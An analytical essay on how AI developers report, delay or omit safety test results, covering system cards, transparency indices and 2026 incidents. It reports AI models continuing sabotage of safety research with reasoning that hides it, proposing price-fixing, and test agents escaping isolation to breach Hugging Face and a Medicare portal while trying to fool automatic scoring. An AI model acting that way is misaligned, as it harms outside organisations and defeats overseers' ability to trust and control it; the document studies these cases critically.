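OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and promoted its programming scores. AllSides (2025), reproducing a TechCrunch report, notes that the model came without a safety report and that OpenAI did not seem to plan one. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". According to Nolan, the argument was that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks.

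This argument is reasonable for dangerous capabilities. If a company's tests show that a stronger model gives little help to someone making a biological weapon, then a weaker model from the same company probably gives little help either. The company could say so in a sentence and point to the stronger model's card.

The argument fails for most other safety questions because weaker models are not reliably safer. A model can score lower in mathematics and still give worse answers to a suicidal caller, or be more vulnerable to prompt injection. The charity would want the rate of harmful replies for the model it was about to use, and knowing that o3 is better at reasoning would not help it estimate that rate.

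The security company SplxAI tested GPT-4.1, and one of its researchers, Jurinčić, told CyberScoop that the team needed four to five hours to write an effective prompt for it. A less technical organisation would be more likely to reuse its old prompt and take on any new vulnerabilities. Jurinčić expected many businesses to do this, because OpenAI's marketing kept comparing GPT-4.1 with the model most of its business customers already used. Customers who upgrade need to know how the two models differ in safety, even if neither is at the frontier.

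GPT-4.1 also plausibly met the threshold for a frontier model in the July 2023 commitments. OpenAI instead compared it with its own best models of 2025. Under that approach, a company can exempt a widely used product from a safety report if it has a better model.

### "Tested, but not yet written up": Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. By 17 July it had published no system card and had not told Fortune whether one existed or would follow, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. The explanation came from an adviser. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, denied on X that xAI had done no safety testing and said it had run dangerous-capability evaluations. He did not give the results. (A card followed in August.)

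Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's lack of reporting "reckless" and asked which tests the company had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results showed a need for more safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, but a customer would have the same questions.

Users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI acknowledged this, explained that the model did this to align its answers with the company's, and published the prompt changes it made in response. This was fairly open, though it came after users had already encountered the fault. A model card published at launch might not have helped, because nobody outside xAI knows whether its tests had detected the behaviour.

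If a company says it tested a model and the reader believes it, that rules out the worst explanation for a missing card, which is that the company did no testing. But the charity still has no failure rate to compare with its limit, and it can't tell from the statement which version the company tested or whether the safeguards were on.

A safety report takes time to write because someone has to check the figures and remove details that would help an attacker, and rushing makes errors more likely. But a company that uses its safety tests to decide whether to release a model must have the main results in readable form before launch, so it could publish a short summary that day and the full report later. A company that releases the model first and writes the report later has put the launch date ahead of the report, since it could have waited until the report was ready, as Anthropic did with Claude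 Fable 5.

### "The same underlying model": OpenAI's Pro versions

OpenAI sells some of its models in a more expensive "Pro" version. The Pro version is probably the same trained model run with more computation. The model works on a problem several times in parallel, and software selects or combines the answers. When OpenAI released o3-pro in 2025, it said the product used the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to the o3 system card.

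OpenAI set out the argument more fully in its GPT-5 system card. It considered its results for the ordinary "thinking" version strong proxies for the Pro version, so it did not repeat most of the tests. It made an exception for biology because the ordinary version was already close to the "High" risk threshold and OpenAI recognised that extra computation could raise the scores further.

A simple calculation shows why the exception was sensible. Suppose a model solves a difficult laboratory problem on 30% of attempts. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.7 to the power of 10, or about 3%, so software that could always recognise a correct answer would raise the success rate to about 97%. The gain is usually smaller because real attempts are not fully independent and real selection makes mistakes, but it can still put a model over a threshold that the ordinary version does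 not reach.

GPT-5.2 Pro followed on 11 December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, neither with its own card. The card OpenAI published with GPT-5.4 covered only the Thinking version. Two outside researchers had found the gap by accident. They meant to run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Thinking but ran it on the Pro version instead, at a cost of $6,000, and noticed that the scores were considerably higher.

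The researchers first wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro without any safety evaluations. After readers responded, they added a prominent correction, writing that Pro was probably the Thinking model with additional software and computation, and that the practice went back at least to o3-pro. They still recommended that outsiders test such products soon after release, because nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the company had repeated the biology tests, as it had for GPT-5.

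"Same underlying model" is the most useful of the four reasons to a reader on launch day, because it refers them to an existing document with results. Those results probably carry over well for traits that depend little on computation, such as the model's tone when it refuses a request. They carry over less well for hard technical tasks, which are the main reason people buy Pro. When o3-pro came out, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, proposed that if the company had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should say so. One paragraph would be enough to list which tests OpenAI had repeated and explain why it expected the others to come out the same.

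### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's comparable product, Deep Think, is a mode that gives a Gemini model more time to reason. Google used to treat the mode as needing its own safety work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* is dated 1 August 2025, and The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that Google's own analysis of that version raised new safety questions. When Google announced Gemini 3 that November, safety testers got Deep Think before subscribers did, according to Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*.

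On 12 February 2026, Google released a major update to Gemini 3 Deep Think to its top-tier subscribers and selected researchers and businesses. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) describes tests in mathematics, coding, physics and chemistry but contains no safety results.

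In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher gives the account of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies. The group asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations, which Google promises in its safety framework to carry out when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

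The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a slightly different account of Google's corrected position in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. He says Google did not think the improvement triggered its framework's requirements, but had run more tests anyway and would share them soon. He welcomes the tests but calls it unacceptable that Google delayed and that it claimed the tests were optional.

While people still thought that only the computation had changed, Noam Brown of OpenAI defended the release. He argued that anyone willing to spend enough could already outperform Deep Think by building a system around an existing model, so the release added little danger. He said developers should measure what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computation per question when the model first comes out. Mowshowitz replied that if Google's software was no better than what outsiders could build, Google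 should already have tested Gemini 3 Pro with such software, and if it was better, Google needed to test it separately. He also thought that making an expensive method easy to use increases what an attacker can do. Brown's proposal is good, but it would have required more testing of Gemini 3 Pro at launch, so it does little to justify relying on the tests Google had already run.

A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model. If so, users had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited the previous model's evaluation. Gallagher says only that the evidence suggests this.

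Google's publications support most of the inference. Its launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, calls the new model the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think results. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, lists the February system with the same 84.6% score and describes the mode as built on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The scores also suggest that most of the jump that alarmed people came from the new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rather than from Deep Think. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports that an earlier Deep Think preview, which did run on Gemini 3 Pro, scored 45.1% on the same benchmark at about a hundred times the cost of the ordinary model. The extra computation had therefore added 14 points to Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without Deep Think, and Deep Think added only 7.5 points to that.

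"Entirely new" may be too strong, since Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro, according to the card. The spokesperson may have had that relationship in mind, or may not have known which version was running. There is no published evidence that anyone at Google meant to mislead the Midas Project, but a customer who followed the first answer would have read test results for a different and weaker model.

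Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) also shows that the tests existed. Google ran a full evaluation under its framework, focusing on Deep Think mode, and found that the model reached none of the framework's critical capability levels, the points at which a model could do severe harm without further safeguards. In cybersecurity, the model crossed the lower "alert" threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode after accounting for its cost. This is mild evidence for Brown's view that Deep Think itself added little danger.

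The new model's results still differed from the old model's. Its average score on a set of AI research tasks was 1.27, up from 1.04, where 1 is a human baseline. In one task it cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution took 94. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google judged that none of these results reached an alert threshold, and it may well be right. But a researcher who studies these abilities would have wanted the figures on 12 February, and the older model's report could not have included them.

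The card does not include the date Google finished the tests. If Google finished them before 12 February, it could have published the main findings with the update. If they were still running, Google's statement that the tests confirmed the model was safe to launch is harder to understand.

### What a missing report shows

In September 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a much larger count, covering nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. The Indian Express reports that the firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September. SemiAnalysis looked for specific results tied to a named model, such as results on harmful output, resistance to attack, privacy or dangerous capabilities, and did not count general claims that a company had trained or tested a model for safety.

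| SemiAnalysis's finding | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

Only nine of the 31 models with a published result had one on launch day. The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

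SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for the United States, so these figures do not show that Chinese developers publish less than American ones. Because the nine companies averaged 95 releases each, the count must include many minor versions, which American developers do not always document separately either. A count limited to each company's most capable models would be more informative.

SemiAnalysis notes that companies may have tested the 813 models privately. Other organisations in China also test models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a safety benchmark that a government-affiliated research institute has run since April 2024. Chatbots must also register with the state internet regulator, but ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* explains that this requires developers to align their models with "core socialist values". Registration is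 therefore poor evidence that a model won't help with a cyberattack.

The American cases show the same gap between testing and reporting. Gemini 3.1 Pro's card confirmed tests that Deep Think users could not see a week earlier, and Google and Hendrycks both said that testing had been done even though a report was missing. In the GPT-5 card, by contrast, OpenAI stated that it had not repeated most tests on the Pro version. So outsiders cannot tell on launch day whether a missing card means that the company ran no tests, ran them and found nothing worrying, or ran them and found something it would rather not publish.

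How suspicious a reader should be of a late safety report depends on why the company tends to publish late. Imagine a developer that has released 100 models, 10 of them with worrying test results. If it publishes late half the time regardless of the results, about 5 of its 50 late reports will contain worrying results. That is one in ten, the same as for its models overall, so a delay is no evidence of bad results. If it publishes late for 8 of the 10 worrying models but only 9 of the other 90, then 8 of its 17 late reports contain worrying results, and a missing report is a serious warning.

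Readers seldom know which of these developers they are dealing with, and a company with good results can easily set itself apart by publishing on time. Critics can weaken the incentive to publish if they go through the published cards line by line and ignore the missing ones. During the Deep Think episode, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin said it was appropriate to scrutinize companies that disclose risks, but objected that companies publishing nothing were escaping scrutiny.

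## What do published safety reports leave out?

A system card published on launch day can still mislead readers. The developer chooses which tests to report, how much to explain about them, which models to compare and what to put in the summary, and each choice can hide a result that readers need.

### Five ways a report can be partial

A developer can stop reporting results that it used to publish. Earlier Anthropic cards gave results for direct prompt injection, in which the person using the model is the attacker, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic left those results out of its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, explaining in a footnote that the section now covers only attacks by third parties, such as instructions hidden in an email. This is a mild case because Anthropic disclosed the omission. But a company that offers a chatbot to the public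 also has hostile users, and it can no longer use this benchmark to check whether the new model resists them better than the old one did.

A developer can also publish a score without fully explaining the test. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI reported a score of 96.3% for GPT-5.5 on a prompt-injection test, down from 99.8% for GPT-5.4-Thinking, without describing exactly what the test measures. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, successful attacks rose from 2 in 1,000 to 37 in 1,000. Even then, a business would need to know how many tries each attacker had to estimate the risk to its own inbox. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 in 0.1% of cases with one try and in 4.8% with a hundred tries.

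Published safety reports sometimes leave out relevant comparisons. Anthropic's launch post for Mythos 5 compared the model's misaligned behaviour only with that of Opus 4.8, which was at a similar level. Only the card adds that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, did slightly better. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), developers do not consistently report how well people do on the same dangerous-capability tests as models, and some say a model scored "above human average" without defining how expert those people were.

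A report's summary may omit an unfavourable result that appears in the full text. Anthropic's executive summary describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to its two predecessors in resisting attacks, and mentions tests in coding and computer use as well as a record result on Gray Swan's benchmark. It doesn't mention web browsing. With Anthropic's safeguards at the time, hidden instructions in the browsing test succeeded in 6.5% of attempts against Mythos 5, compared with 2.0% for Mythos Preview and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic then built new safeguards that cut the rate to zero on the same test, but it was still planning to deploy them on publication day, so anyone about to let the model browse the web had reason to wait.

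Finally, outsiders may not be able to repeat a test. To measure destructive behaviour, Anthropic took records of its own staff's coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each record off just before the destructive step and had other models continue from there. This is more realistic than an invented scenario, but only Anthropic has the records. Readers have to trust its choice of sessions and the scores, which another Claude model assigned.

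### The Simula analysis

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, examined the June card in detail and summarised the results in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The researchers set out to assess the documents rather than the models, and compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

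They found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, and others need a very large computing budget or a model configuration that Anthropic doesn't sell. At the time, outsiders could not have repeated even the simpler tests because, according to Simula, Anthropic had switched off both models worldwide to comply with a US export-control directive.

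The researchers also looked at contamination, which happens when test questions end up in a model's training data, so that a high score may partly reflect memory. They judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google did about contamination and about how its model compared with competitors'. But they found that Anthropic had stopped giving some details about contaminated data that it used to give.

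Their sharpest criticism concerns results that had got worse since earlier models. They say the card reports these quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and call this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows. They name three areas: sabotage of safety research, prompt injection, and conversations about self-harm. (They also object to a safeguard that weakened the model's work on some tasks without telling the user.)

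The card's figures on self-harm partly support the criticism. Anthropic tested long conversations through its API, the service that software developers build on, with no system prompt. Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time and Mythos 5 54%, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview and 74% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The margins of error are as wide as 14 points, so the drop is likely but not certain. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat product, Fable 5 reached 96%, well above Opus 4.8's 85%. This supports the executive summary's claim that the prompt largely dealt with the decline, at least for people who use Anthropic's app. But the summary leaves out that the new prompt was less effective at correcting one fault, telling people that self-harm works as a way of coping.

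Still, Anthropic published these figures even though it had more flattering ones. On single messages about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 gave harmless answers 99.34% of the time. "Harmless" may be an easier standard than "appropriate", but a card with only the 99.34% figure would have badly misled a helpline.

Simula's summary is too sweeping on prompt injection. Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview in coding, computer use and browsing. But it did better than any earlier model on Gray Swan's benchmark, and attacks on it in coding tests succeeded in 0.45% of attempts, compared with 7.03% for Opus 4.8.

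### Seven times more likely to do what?

According to Simula, testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos 5 was "about seven times more likely to compromise safety research tasks" than older versions. If true, this would be alarming, especially to a lab that wanted to use the model for safety research. AISI's own account of the test, printed in the card, is more complicated.

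AISI had each model act as a research assistant inside an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. In one set of tests, the model began the work normally, and Mythos 5 never sabotaged anything. In another, the testers gave each model a prepared record of earlier work in which it appeared to have already begun the sabotage. Mythos 5 continued the sabotage 14% of the time, Mythos Preview 2%, and Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 1% each.

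The sevenfold increase is therefore real, but it compares Mythos 5 only with Mythos Preview. The increase over the two Opus models is fourteenfold. More importantly, these figures describe how often the model continues sabotage that is already under way, a condition Simula's summary leaves out. A laboratory that read only the summary would probably think Mythos 5 was likely to start sabotaging its work. It would also miss the favourable result that Mythos 5 partly refused 7.2% of the safety research tasks, compared with 14.6% to 18.1% for the other models.

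AISI warned that models may never meet the situation behind the 14% figure in real use, but it called the increase noteworthy because a model that drifts into misbehaviour and then keeps going is more dangerous than one that stops. When Mythos 5 continued the misbehaviour and the prepared record included reasoning, its own reasoning did not match its output in 69% of cases. AISI counts this mismatch as covert behaviour. The rate was similar for Mythos Preview and zero for Opus 4.8.

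Simula is right about where Anthropic put the result. The executive summary doesn't mention it. In a list of key findings on page 100, Anthropic reports, without numbers, that the model continues such behaviour more readily, and adds that the company does not find this "fully novel or actively dangerous". The percentages appear thirty pages later. Anthropic did print AISI's conclusions at length, including the critical ones, so the result was available to anyone who read that far.

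Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and calls them a pattern across frontier developers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says in its introduction that the company is releasing the model with its "strongest set of safeguards to date". OpenAI describes these safeguards as protection against misuse, so the claim is compatible with a worse prompt-injection score. But someone who read only the introduction would hardly expect any kind of security to have worsened. Under the reasoning in *Canterbury*, the fact that competitors do the same is no excuse.

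### A checklist for biological and chemical tests

McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard that turns complaints like these into a checklist anyone can use to assess a report. They drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It applies to benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and has six parts.

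| Part | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The capability and the threat that the test concerns; any score that would establish or rule out a dangerous capability; a sample question and response |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions; their type and the scoring method; how the developer wrote the grading criteria and checked their quality. For human graders: who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. For an AI grader: the model and any changes to it, the grading process, and whether anyone compared it with other graders |
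| Elicitation (getting the model to do its best) | The exact model version; which safeguards were on, and any adjustments to the testing; the techniques, in enough detail to follow |
| Model's performance | Representative figures such as the average and the maximum; the uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | If people took the test: who they were and how the developer recruited them, how they scored and how their test differed, and how the developer got them to do their best. If not: why not, and another point of comparison |
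| Interpretation | The overall conclusion and how the evidence supports it; what result would have disproved it, and whether the developer registered this in advance; predictions for the near future; how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment; any notable disagreements |

A small omission from such a report can reverse its conclusion. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 60% on 100 questions about laboratory problems, while experts averaged 70%, and concludes that the model is below expert level. A reader with the checklist would ask whether the model's safeguards were on during the test. If they were, and the model refused 30 questions, it got 60 of the other 70 right, or 86%. Someone who bypassed the safeguards might then get better help than an expert could give.

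The checklist is useful outside biology too. AISI's account of the sabotage test gives neither the number of runs nor a margin of error, so a reader can't tell whether the gap between 1% and 2% is more than chance. It is therefore hard to say whether the rise was closer to sevenfold or fourteenfold.

Some answers could help an attacker. For these, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave the details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as AISI, and include a statement from that body in the report. This tiered disclosure lets readers know that details are missing and who has seen them.

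STREAM grades how well a company reports a test, not how good the test was. It is much better at exposing gaps in the tests a report includes than at revealing tests the report never mentions. Registering tests in advance would help reveal those missing tests, and so would the question about disagreements, if companies answered it honestly.

### What transparency scores measure

Checking one card closely takes weeks, so several research groups have instead tried to score many developers at once. The best known of these efforts is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in 2023. It gives companies one point for each item they disclose from a list of 100, covering subjects such as training data, energy use, safety tests and the product's effects on society. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies.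 The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14.

The fall in the average score overstates how much more secretive companies have become. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, explains that the researchers changed the items for the first time and made several harder to satisfy. They also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the average would be about 49. Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before, so the researchers had to gather information on six companies themselves.

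Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Refusing to take part is also a way of withholding information.

On safety, the index agrees with the more detailed studies. Wan and colleagues found that companies generally disclose evaluations of their models' risks, but often say little about their methods and give too little detail for anyone to reproduce the results. Only some let outsiders test a model before release. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

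The AI Transparency Atlas uses only public documents and gives extra weight to safety. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the contents of 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, performance metrics and computing requirements. About 65% discussed safety evaluation, often superficially, and about 20% discussed interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Few of these are frontier models, so the results are better evidence of general disclosure habits than of OpenAI's or Google's.

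In a separate exercise, three language models searched for documentation on 50 AI models and voted on how complete it was. Reporting on deception was the weakest area. Each model could earn up to 4 points for this, and the 50 models together lost 148 of the possible 200.

The Atlas puts xAI among the best-documented developers, at about 80%, while the 2025 index puts it joint last. Both could be right, because xAI may cover many safety topics and still reveal little about its data, computing or business. Neither score shows whether a company is candid about its results. A card with a detailed section on every topic would score well in the Atlas even if it left out the worst result in each one.

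A more recent project follows individual test results. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, on capabilities as well as safety. In 96.5% of cases the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt. Where a developer and an outsider had reported the same test, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of these fields and the developers none. (Part of that gap may come from the database, which converts outsiders' results from standard testing software more easily than it can read a company's PDF.)

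The researchers also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so almost every published score is unconfirmed. When more than one party had reported a result, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

### When leaving something out is reasonable

A company cannot publish everything, and readers wouldn't want it to. Even professional readers skim, so they could miss the browsing result on page 97 of the June card or the sabotage figures on page 130. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next version's card of more than 200 pages, focuses on what changed because such cards now come out so often. A weakness that stays the same from one card to the next may get little attention after it first appears. Adding pages makes this worse, so a good summary probably helps more readers than another appendix.

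Developers also have good reason to drop some tests. When every new model scores close to 100%, a test no longer separates safe models from unsafe ones, and it can make a company look more secure than it is. Thezvi thought that 99.8% on OpenAI's prompt-injection test was too high for the test to be realistic. Anthropic warns in its card that a fixed set of known attacks gives false confidence because real attackers adapt. It has kept Gray Swan's benchmark mainly for continuity while building harder tests. Requiring developers to report every old test forever would fill cards with scores that mean very little.

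These are good reasons for dropping a test, but not for doing it silently. The company can state in one sentence which test it dropped and why, as Anthropic does in its footnote. It can also run the old and new models on the replacement test and print both scores, so that readers can still compare them. Anthropic does this in many of its tables and notes that the older models' figures differ from those in earlier cards because the tests have changed. The case for a shorter report is weakest when the new model did worse on the omitted test.

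Developers sometimes volunteer information that makes them look bad. Anthropic (2026) corrected its Mythos Preview card the day after publishing it. Among other changes, it removed a quotation that had come from a different model and revised an outside group's findings to match the latest version of that group's report. Its June card included tests by Andon Labs, an outside company that has models run simulated vending-machine businesses. In those tests, Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to propose price-fixing, which it had already described as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation".

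Before publishing the June card, Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview access to many of the company's internal chat channels and asked it whether the draft chapter on alignment misrepresented or left out anything important. The model's review, which Anthropic published, described the chapter as fair but listed three gaps. The chapter did not recount every problem that staff had found and fixed during development, gave less detail in a few places that Anthropic considered commercially sensitive, and did not explain some decisions that staff had expected would worsen certain safety results. Anthropic thought the review was reasonable but slightly too favorable. A company's own model is a poor substitute for an independent auditor, but outsiders could not have compiled this list because they cannot read the chat channels.

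## What happens to test results that developers do not report at once?

Unreported test results are hard to study because outsiders learn of one only if the developer publishes it later, an insider leaks it, an outside tester finds the same problem, or someone affected by it notices. All four happened in 2026. Most of the cases involved AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) that got into real organisations' computer systems during testing or training.

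These cases overrepresent incidents involving outsiders' systems, because an agent that enters another company's system leaves traces there, while a bad score on a biology test stays on the developer's own computers. Suppose developers hold 100 worrying results that they haven't published, and 10 of them involve outsiders' systems. If outsiders discover five of those 10, and leaks reveal three of the other 90, the public knows of eight cases, five of which involve outsiders' systems. The 2026 cases are therefore much better evidence of how companies handle break-ins than of how they handle disappointing test scores.

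Companies that check their records also appear more often in incident reports, because a company that never looks has nothing to report. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model had got into a real organisation's systems.

### Five cases from 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July while taking a test of hacking ability. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, cited in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July. People familiar with the investigation gave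 a similar account in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, saying that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

The Australian case is the best documented because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws its timeline from them. On 18 June, US time, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI told the government it had found no sign of access to patient records.

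The other three developers had hired the same security firm, Irregular, to run hacking tests. Irregular intended the tests to run without internet access, but a connection was open, and models that were supposed to attack fictional companies reached real ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* reports that Meta blamed a testing misconfiguration. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) cites a source who said that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

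| Event | When the developer knew | When the affected party knew | When the public knew, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, July | 20 July | Before OpenAI did; it detected the attack itself | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent breaches Medicare portal, 18 June | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed on 10 September | Late September, from the Australian prime minister |
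| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | 24 July | Anthropic sent notices on 27 July and had reached two of the three by 30 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Meta model breaches one outside service | Late July, from Irregular | No date given | 5 August, from Meta |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies, May | Late July, from Irregular | No date given | 18 September, from the Wall Street Journal; Google then confirmed it |

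Most of these disclosures go back to Hugging Face. Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that it began after the Hugging Face attack. Irregular alerted Google in the same period. If Hugging Face's security staff had missed the attack, some of the other cases might still be unknown. (OpenAI might have caught its own agents anyway, since one of its monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July.)

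### Failing to notice and failing to tell

A company takes time to notice an incident and more time to report it. Anthropic took about three months to notice its incident and three days to report it. OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the Medicare breach and another four to report it. Slow detection can do as much harm as slow reporting, but a company can't withhold what it doesn't know, so the remedy for slow detection is better monitoring.

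The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify because OpenAI's staff had noticed warning signs beforehand. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond earlier.

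When OpenAI staff saw agents get out of the test environment in May, the attack on Hugging Face had not yet happened, so the failure to report the escapes then was mainly poor judgement about a warning. But OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, described the environment as "highly isolated" and did not mention the escapes (OpenAI, 2026). The statement did call its findings preliminary, and whoever wrote it may not have known about the escapes. OpenAI staff said at a conference on 5 August that the activity had begun in May, and the technical report of 26 August added that colleagues had seen some of it at the time.

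The first statement also seems to have got the agents' aim wrong. OpenAI wrote that they were after the test's answers. METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, which OpenAI had asked to investigate, concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Other developers could act on the statement without knowing the agents' aim. Anthropic began its own search two days after the statement and had found all three of its incidents a day later, which is a good argument for publishing early and correcting the details afterwards rather than waiting for the full story.

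OpenAI said less about what the attack meant under its own rules. Its safety framework requires it to halt development of a model that reaches the "critical" level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, asked whether the models had reached that level. The company did not answer, but promised a technical report. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought they had reached it on a plain reading of the framework, but admitted that the wording was open to dispute. Taking a few weeks to settle a difficult classification is reasonable, but OpenAI could still have told Nolan that it had not decided, and whether it would keep training the models in the meantime.

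### Four weeks of silence about Medicare

By 12 August OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach, so the five-question test applies from then on. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had to decide whether to repair the portal or take it offline. The information clearly mattered to that decision, since the agency's staff were strengthening the system within days of reading OpenAI's email. Whatever OpenAI had promised, the agency had a strong claim to be told because OpenAI's own agent had broken in. The agency had apparently noticed nothing in the twelve weeks since.

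Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying that the response "was not good enough" and that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". This suggests that OpenAI waited because it wanted to know more before it wrote to the agency. It should instead have sent a short warning first and a fuller account later, and a private email would not have told any attacker about the weakness. OpenAI therefore wrongfully withheld the breach from the agency for about four weeks, though there is no evidence that it meant to deceive anyone.

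It also chose a poor way to tell the agency, emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, in a daily check. The news took nine days from the email to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, and the government was responsible for most of that delay.

The public learned of the breach in late September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it. OpenAI had published six reports of unexpected behaviour by its models on 16 September, but none covered Medicare. That omission is much easier to defend, because Services Australia had confirmed the weakness only the day before and publicity might have attracted attackers before the repairs were complete.

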